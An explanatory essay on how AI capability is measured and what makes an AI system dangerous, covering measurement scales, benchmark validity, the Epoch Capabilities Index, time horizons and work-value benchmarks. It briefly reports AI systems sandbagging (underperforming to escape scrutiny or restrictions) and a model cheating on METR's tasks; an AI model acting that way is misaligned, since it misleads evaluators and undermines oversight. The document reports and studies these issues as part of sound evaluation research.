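# Can AI capability be measured on a scale, and what makes an AI system dangerous?

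## What it means to rank AI systems and to call one dangerous

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system, which is what people use, consists of a model and the software around it, such as a chat window and content filters. General-purpose AI systems can write, program and solve mathematical problems, and researchers, companies and governments want to know which systems are ahead and by how much. Some rank them by an index number, some by the length of task a system can finish, and some by named levels. Many of the same organisations also set thresholds beyond which a system counts as dangerous and its developer has to take extra care.

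Whether such a ranking measures anything depends on what its tests show and what kind of scale its numbers form. The word "dangerous" has more than one use, and whether it makes sense to draw a line past which systems count as dangerous depends on what the word describes.

### From a score to an ability

Most rankings of AI systems start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. One of its examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is exact match, which gives an answer credit only if it agrees with the stored one.

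If a system gets 90% of the problems right, we know how well it did on those problems. It takes two steps to infer from this what a buyer or a minister wants to know.

The first step is to infer a skill from a score, and this inference can fail for ordinary reasons. The system may have seen the problems during training, or it may have lost marks for giving correct answers in the wrong format. The choice of questions also matters. Bean and colleagues point out that exams for students without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result on one is a poor guide to how well a model handles larger numbers.

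The second step is to infer from the skill whatever people care about, such as usefulness to an accountant, "intelligence", or the power to do harm. A spelling test, for example, can measure spelling almost perfectly without helping to identify good novelists.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its users say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is an abstract quality, such as introversion, that nobody can observe directly. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that the problem of construct validity arises whenever people read a test as a measure of something they can't measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI testing, takes up this point, which applies to benchmarks for "reasoning" but not to rulers.

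To assess the construct validity of a mathematics benchmark, one would check that the problems cover all the important parts of mathematical reasoning (content validity), that high scorers go on to do well on mathematics outside the test (predictive validity), and that scores correlate with scores on other mathematics tests but not with scores on, say, vocabulary tests (convergent and discriminant validity). Validity also depends on the claim the score is used to support. The same score of 90% may be good evidence that a system can do school word problems but weak evidence that it reasons well in general.

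### Order, distance and zero

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensations such as loudness can be measured, and its 19 members never agreed. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought the real dispute was over the meaning of "measurement". He proposed that there are four kinds of scale, which differ in how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they record. Nominal scales, the lowest kind, use numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. The other three kinds matter for ranking AI.

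Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give only the order of the runners, so the winner may have been a second or ten minutes ahead. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 50 and 900 would lose no information. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, is also ordinal.

Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as from 20 to 30. But the zero is a convention, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero. Those two temperatures are about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the higher one is about 10% hotter.

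Different claims about AI require very different things of the scale used to measure it. The claim that system A is better than system B requires only that the scale put the systems in the right order. As long as more skill reliably brings a higher score, nobody has to know how much more skill each extra point represents.

The claim that AI progress is speeding up compares gaps between scores, so it needs an interval scale. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 40 on some index. The gap grows from 10 to 20, which looks like acceleration. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each score gives roughly 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, which looks like steady progress. Dividing 100 by each score and subtracting the result from 100 gives 90, 95 and 97.5, which looks like a slowdown. All three versions put the models in the same order. If the index captures only order, the versions are equally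 valid, and these data can't show whether progress is speeding up.

"Ten times better" also needs a scale with a true zero, meaning no capability at all. A benchmark score of zero means only that a system got no questions right, and a system that fails every question in a hard exam may still be able to do plenty of easier things. The ratio between two systems' scores therefore depends on which questions are included. If one system gets 20 questions right and another gets 40, the second scores twice as high. Add 50 questions that both can answer, and the scores become 70 and 90, so the second no longer scores twice as high, although neither system has changed.

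It is hard to tell whether two intervals on a scale are equal, a problem thermometry faced before AI did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts how the physicist Ernst Mach noticed that the liquids in thermometers do not expand in proportion to one another as they warm, so degrees that look equal by one liquid look unequal by another. Mach concluded that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people agree on a standard. Realists about measurement disagree, holding that at least some quantities have a structure of their own, which instruments approximate better or worse. The same choice between views comes up with AI capability, which has no agreed standard yet.

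An ordinal scale can still be useful. The physicist Norman Campbell, a contemporary of Stevens, held that ordering alone was not measurement, but Stevens was less strict. He thought most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, including those for intelligence, which "try to approximate interval scales". Taking averages on such scales is strictly improper, but he conceded that it often leads to fruitful results, and he advised care with the conclusions.

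### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Benchmarks are mostly designed to measure capability, which is what an AI system can do when set up and prompted well. Propensity is what the system tends to do unprompted. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, and note that the European Union's code of practice for AI refers to propensities as well as capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead distinguishes the two by circumstances, defining capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions and propensities as those it tends to display in real use.

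What a system can do may differ from what it regularly does. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours a certain age or gender, so it regularly fails to produce the best allocation even though it could.

They also argue that more capability only ever helps with a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the sure $10, a reckless one goes for the $500, and both do worse on average than a system in between, which takes the even chance of $30. So a ranking from "less" to "more" suits capabilities better than propensities.

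Capability is also easier to establish than to rule out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Solving a hard problem shows that a system has the ability to do so, unless it got lucky or had seen the answer. But a system may fail because it lacks the ability, was given a poor prompt, or didn't have the right tools. It may also perform below its ability, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call "sandbagging" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. They mention escaping further scrutiny or restrictions as a possible reason.

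An AI system can be dangerous because of its own propensities or because of how people use it. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a tendency of an AI system to act against what people intend or value, or against their norms. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for example by obediently helping a malicious user. A model is also sometimes misaligned without being dangerous, as when it breaks a rule in a harmless attempt to be helpful.

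### Hazard, harm, risk and threshold

Safety engineers split the everyday idea of danger into parts, and a garden swimming pool is enough to show them. The deep water is a hazard, a potential source of harm. A child falling in is a hazardous event, and the harm is the drowning. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give these definitions in urging AI developers to take more from safety engineering than they have so far. (Usage wobbles a little. Bengio and colleagues count events and activities themselves as hazards.)

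A fence around a pool lowers the risk but leaves the hazard unchanged. The only way to remove the hazard is to drain the pool, which means giving up its use. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about nuclear plants, which cannot run without some chance of a radioactive spill. Engineers call the risk that remains after precautions "residual risk," and someone has to decide how much of it to accept.

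Setting a threshold means making that decision in advance. A town council might require a fence round every pool deeper than half a metre. Depth is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for the risk of drowning, since a shallow pool beside a nursery may be more dangerous than a deep one behind a wall. The council could instead limit the risk itself, for example to one drowning a year per million pools. That limit is much closer to what the council cares about, but very hard to check for any particular garden.

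AI thresholds face the same trade-off. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, compares several types:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is fairly easy to measure, but it can miss small models with harmful abilities and catch large ones that have none.
- A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of harm of a given size. It has the most direct link to what happens in the world. Aviation regulators can set such limits per flight hour because they know how aircraft fail, while AI has little comparable history.
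- A capability threshold is a described ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The Forum regards it as a compromise, closer to the harm than computation is and easier to measure than risk.

The word "dangerous" can describe three different things. With a garden pool, it can describe the pool itself, because the water is deep, the pool as installed, with or without a fence and cover, or the whole situation, including the toddler who lives in the house. With AI, these correspond to the model, the product around it, and the circumstances of use. Someone who calls a model dangerous and someone who calls the chatbot built on it safe may both be right, if the chatbot's filters work and nobody can use the model without them.

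The case for considering the situation in which an AI system is used is that the model and the product alone don't determine how much harm is likely. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* observes that the same classification ability matters far more in healthcare or criminal justice than in recommending entertainment. CSIS makes circumstances part of the definition, calling a capability dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. By that standard, the same model poses different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state-run programme, because each starts with different knowledge, money and materials.

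How much danger a new AI system adds also depends on the risks that already exist. A new pool adds little to the risk of drowning at a house on the shore of a lake. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A related term, "uplift", means how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had.

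### The main positions

Some researchers measure AI capability by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single index, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Others want a unit from outside the tests, such as money or working time. Time horizons, for example, measure how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a system can manage. Others prefer named levels, or a profile with a separate entry for each ability. Sceptics doubt that capability is a quantity at all. They think tests can put systems in a rough order, but that the distances between systems come from the choice of test and the assumptions used in the calculation.

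One way to define a dangerous AI system is to set a legal threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training. AI companies have mostly defined danger by ability, listing in their published safety policies what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. A third approach is to judge danger by the risk a system adds and the circumstances of its use: who is using it, what they could already do without it, and what obstacles they still face.

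## One number from many tests

One reason to combine many benchmarks into a single capability index is that each benchmark soon stops being useful. A benchmark can distinguish between systems only while its questions are neither far too hard nor far too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. GPT and GPT-2, early language models from OpenAI, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Epoch AI finds that systems get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within one to three years, so a single test can't show how fast progress was over a longer period.

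Most models have also been given different tests. Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have held 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. Two models released a few years apart might have no test in common.

Two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark can still be compared by putting every model and benchmark on one scale and linking them through a chain of overlapping results. This method reuses existing scores, so it doesn't require new tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date.

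### From scores to a scale

The method assumes that each model has one number for its capability and that each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. Together they give the score to expect:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens near 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. A model one unit below should score 27%, and a model two units below should score 12%.

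The slope sets how fast a benchmark's scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on the index's current scale. On WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks and has a slope of 0.08, a model must gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it must gain about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, but it works over a narrower range.

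The formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It was first used to compare students who had sat different exams. Item response theory normally works question by question, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score because many benchmarks lack results for individual questions. They concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the models had not changed.

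Suppose three models have taken two tests, X and Y, each with a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on X and model B scores 88%. That puts A level with X's difficulty and B 2 units above A. On Y, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, so B is 1 unit below Y's difficulty and C is 1 unit above it. C is therefore 2 units above B and 4 above A, though A and C share no test. With A at zero, the formula also predicts the two missing scores:

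| Model | Capability | Test X (difficulty 0) | Test Y (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 5% (predicted) |
| B | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| C | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 73% |

These predictions make the method testable. If A took test Y and scored 40%, something in the assumptions would have to be wrong.

In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance, and they affect the result. If X had a slope of 2, the same two scores would put B only 1 unit above A. Comparing the slopes of two tests requires at least two models that have taken both, and real scores are noisy, so the calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a standard program to adjust them to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. They left out models with three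 or fewer results, which would have been only weakly linked to the rest.

They also used regularisation, a small penalty on large parameter values. Without it, the best fit for a model that scored 100% on every test it took would be infinite capability, because the curve never quite reaches 100%. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. That starting range now helps keep the estimates within bounds. A model enters the index only if at least four of its test scores lie between 10% and 90%, and each model gets a 90% interval along with its index score.

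Data cannot determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Only the difference between capability and difficulty matters, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Multiplying them all by 5 and dividing every slope by 5 also changes no prediction. Celsius fixes its zero and its unit with the freezing and boiling points of water, and the ECI uses two models as anchors. It defines Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, as 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, as 150. If A and C were the anchors in the example above, B would be at 140 and both tests would have a slope of 0.2.

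Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. These equal intervals come from the S-curve, not from the two anchors. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, every 10 points multiply a model's odds (marks gained divided by marks lost) by about 7.4, wherever it starts. But Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well, so the data alone don't show that the S-curve is the right choice. Critics dispute whether distances on the scale mean anything beyond the formula.

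### What the makers find

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind the current index, which covers 264 models released since 2023. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own testing, and others come from outside leaderboards or from the developers. Epoch AI corrects for lucky guesses, so 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options counts as zero. It also corrects for known errors in the tests, which can be numerous. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers. If a model has taken a benchmark under several settings, only its best score counts, which suits a measure of capability.

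On their original scale, Ho and colleagues found that the best available models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This rate does not depend on a few particular tests, since they got a median of 0.54 when they repeated the calculation 100 times, dropping a random share of the benchmarks each time. They also found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, at about 1 unit against 0.6, although many people found it less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later step feel smaller, and they warn that the estimates for older models are based on little data.

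Researchers can also use a long series of scores to look for changes in the pace of progress. In the same data, the leading models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. In tests on simulated data, the method for detecting acceleration usually caught a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Ho and colleagues therefore treat a detection as a reason to investigate further.

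Later data from Epoch AI show the same pattern. The top score rose by 14 points a year between the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and September 2026. It rose by 6 points a year with earlier kinds of model. But the speed-up may not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it mainly in measures that rely on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training.

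The index also helps researchers distinguish progress due to better methods from progress due to more computation. Ho and colleagues compared capability with the computation used in training, and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain, since results for different families of models ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

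The best evidence that the index captures something beyond the benchmarks it is built from came from a comparison with time horizons, the lengths of task that systems can manage. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, while the median figure for a single benchmark was 62%. This was fairly strong evidence because the scores didn't use time horizons. But time horizons are now among the index's 59 benchmarks, so agreement between the two has become weaker evidence.

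### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues modelled capability as one number to see whether the simplest version would be informative, though they don't believe capability is one number. The model predicts scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data. Its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google DeepMind's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Factor studies examine how many separate abilities lie behind such patterns.

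The index works worst for narrow specialists, which Epoch AI warns may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, has an ECI of 96, while Llama 2-7B, a general model about a fifth of its size, has 98, although their intervals overlap. This seriously limits the index as a way to look for danger, since a system could be exceptionally good at one harmful task without its score standing out. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, for example, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

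Which model ranks first also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Its overall lead of 2 points is small compared with the interval for an earlier leader, Claude Fable 5, which ran from 159 to 166.

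The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. For example, developers can tune a model to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results developers publish with benchmarks they ignore. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the published ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

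High scores also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Some developers now calculate their own versions of the ECI, and the choice of tests can change the result. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares results for Anthropic's model Mythos. Outside estimates using Epoch AI's version put Mythos on the existing trend, but on Anthropic's version it appeared to make about six months of progress in two months. Todd guesses that Anthropic includes more programming tasks and more tasks in which a model acts on its own. OpenAI also has a version, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the contents of the company's safety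 documentation for those models. An ECI score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which developer's or organization's tests it is based on.

### Averages and head-to-head ratings

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category counting for 25%. Raschka, who tracks the index, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in those categories, which gives 26 overall. Anyone can check the sum, and it needs no assumption about curves. But somebody has to choose the weights. If knowledge work counted for 40% and each of the others for 20%, the same model would get 29.

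Averages are comparable only between models tested on the same set of tests, so when the set changes, new scores can't be compared with old ones. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on this index, according to the software vendor Improvado. In November, after Artificial Analysis had revised its set of tests, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the same model at about 57. The ECI handles such changes better because it keeps old and new tests in one calculation, although its scores also shift slightly as new results are added.

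Elo ratings, which come from chess, don't need an answer key. On the public site LMArena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the site calculates ratings from those votes. The calculation resembles the ECI's, but with an opponent in place of a test. The same S-shaped curve converts the gap between two ratings into an expected share of wins. Under the usual chess formula, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

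An Elo gap therefore corresponds to a specific chance of winning, but as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, it doesn't translate into anything beyond beating others. Voters may also prefer an answer for its style, or miss an error in it. But these ratings have no ceiling, and they can cover work with no single right answer. Epoch AI leaves them out of the ECI, which needs scores between 0 and 1.

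In November 2026 these methods mostly agreed on which models were best, but not always on their order. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. The same two models held the top two places on the ECI. In AA-3D, where human graders rate the interactive 3D scenes that models build, Astra led Fable 1318 to 1271. If those ratings follow the chess formula, Astra would win about 57% of direct comparisons. The previous versions of the two models had split the rankings more evenly in September. Improvado reported that they tied on the Artificial Analysis index, Astra led on Epoch AI's index, and Fable led on LMArena's ranking of agents, where the error bars overlapped.

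## Capability in outside units: length of task and value of work

GPT-6 Astra scores slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but an employer can't tell from this how much more work it could take on. Hours and dollars would be easier to interpret because people already measure work in them.

The best-known measure in such units is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, with particular attention to the risks of systems that act on their own.

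A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time a system can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR times tasks and finds the horizon

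*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, and METR enlarged the set to 228 in January 2026. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they range in length from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks the answer.

A task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

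To measure how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which treats doublings as equal steps. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

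*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with too few usable times at 29%. For these tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate or on how long the task took someone who was checking it for errors.

METR then connects a model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation,

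log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the chance of success is 50%. A higher α means a more capable system. The log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles. METR estimates α and β for each system, and gives related tasks less weight so that one large group of similar tasks can't dominate the result.

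The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds reach zero, which is 2 to the power α/β. This allows a simpler way of writing the same curve, using the S-shaped function σ from the capability index:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(horizon ÷ task length))

Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds are 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, which is about an 80% chance of success. A 4-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.4 and the chance is about 20%.

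| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.7 | 33% |
| 4 hours | −1.4 | 20% |

This system's 80% horizon is therefore about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.35, the 80% horizon would be under 4 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be an hour. Many employers would want more than 80% reliability, but this system's 99% horizon is only about 38 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because they would require many very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

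*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple explanation for why longer tasks are harder, in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. The success rate of a system with a one-hour horizon would then halve with each additional hour of task length. This gives 84% on 15-minute tasks, close to METR's curve, but 6% on 4-hour tasks, where METR's curve gives 20%.

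A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, some of which the model may always complete and others never. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success depended a good deal on something other than length.

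### The trend, and the shortage of hard tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon among available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023.

The later, faster trend has continued. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate that horizons have doubled every 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new METR results based on a revised set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling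 every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate of doubling every seven months.

Progress has surprised even people close to the work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, expected about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra has reached the top of Cotra's range.

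Exact values have become less reliable as they have grown. METR's task set, like other benchmarks, measures poorly once systems pass nearly every task. The curve then crosses 50% at a length longer than most of the tasks, and small changes in the data or method can shift that point greatly. In January, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was soon too few, and since May METR has marked measurements above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

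Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a kind of penalty on large values that the capability index has also used. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

Cheating can have a far larger effect. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. R&D World reports that METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, put the horizon at 11.3 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

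Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. Four attempts at one 40-hour task would take 160 hours of professional work, and some attempts would fail. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to predict how long people would need for a task from how well AI models do on it, which would avoid a new human study for every benchmark. This approach requires the link between human time and AI success to hold for tasks nobody has timed, which is uncertain when someone applies time horizons to a new kind of work.

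The human times are uncertain even for the tasks METR already has. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for this. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some professionals fail probably takes longer than the successful times suggest. If the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. The trend could still be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. The published data can't be used to check whether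 this happened.

So the evidence for rapid growth on METR's kind of task is much better than the evidence for any particular current value. (Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also suggests that equal multiples of the horizon don't always mean equal gains in ability.)

### Paying for the result

The time a task takes people doesn't measure what anyone would pay for it. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 come closer to measuring value by using work that professionals do for a living.

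OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. A task might call for a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of cases. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

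A GDPval score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or draws. Despite the name, it isn't a share of GDP, though OpenAI did use economic statistics to choose the occupations. A score of 71% doesn't mean that a model can do 71% of the work in these jobs. The tasks come with the necessary files and a clear request, whereas people in these jobs also have to find out what the client wants, chase missing information and revise.

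The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects instead. Its 240 projects include architecture, animation and game design, and clients had paid freelancers an average of several hundred dollars for each. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent met this standard on six projects, or 2.5%. The index also adds up the dollar value of the projects each agent completes.

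Both sets of launch results come from models that are now more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Within two months, one benchmark based on paid work suggested that AI was close to matching professionals, and another suggested that it could do almost none of their work. Freelance projects are typically longer than GDPval's tasks, often need several kinds of file that must fit together, and fail if one important part is unusable. A claim about the "economic value" AI can produce therefore depends heavily on how the work is divided into tasks.

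Dollars are also an unstable unit. If AI systems become good at translation, the price of translation is likely to fall, and the same system will then appear less valuable. The time a skilled person needs to do the task without AI doesn't fall with the price, although people who work with AI may eventually forget how long that was.

AI companies have begun to publish related figures about their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This figure measures cost, which can rise because people switch to a more expensive model. Another question in the report came closer to measuring value. The median of 101 respondents said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three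 months of access to the best agents.

Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, weighting each task by human working time. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, which makes the figure harder to interpret.

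### Whether the units carry over to real work

An AI system that can do an hour-long programming task by itself half the time may not save time for programmers who use it. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work, reports that AI made the developers 19% slower. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

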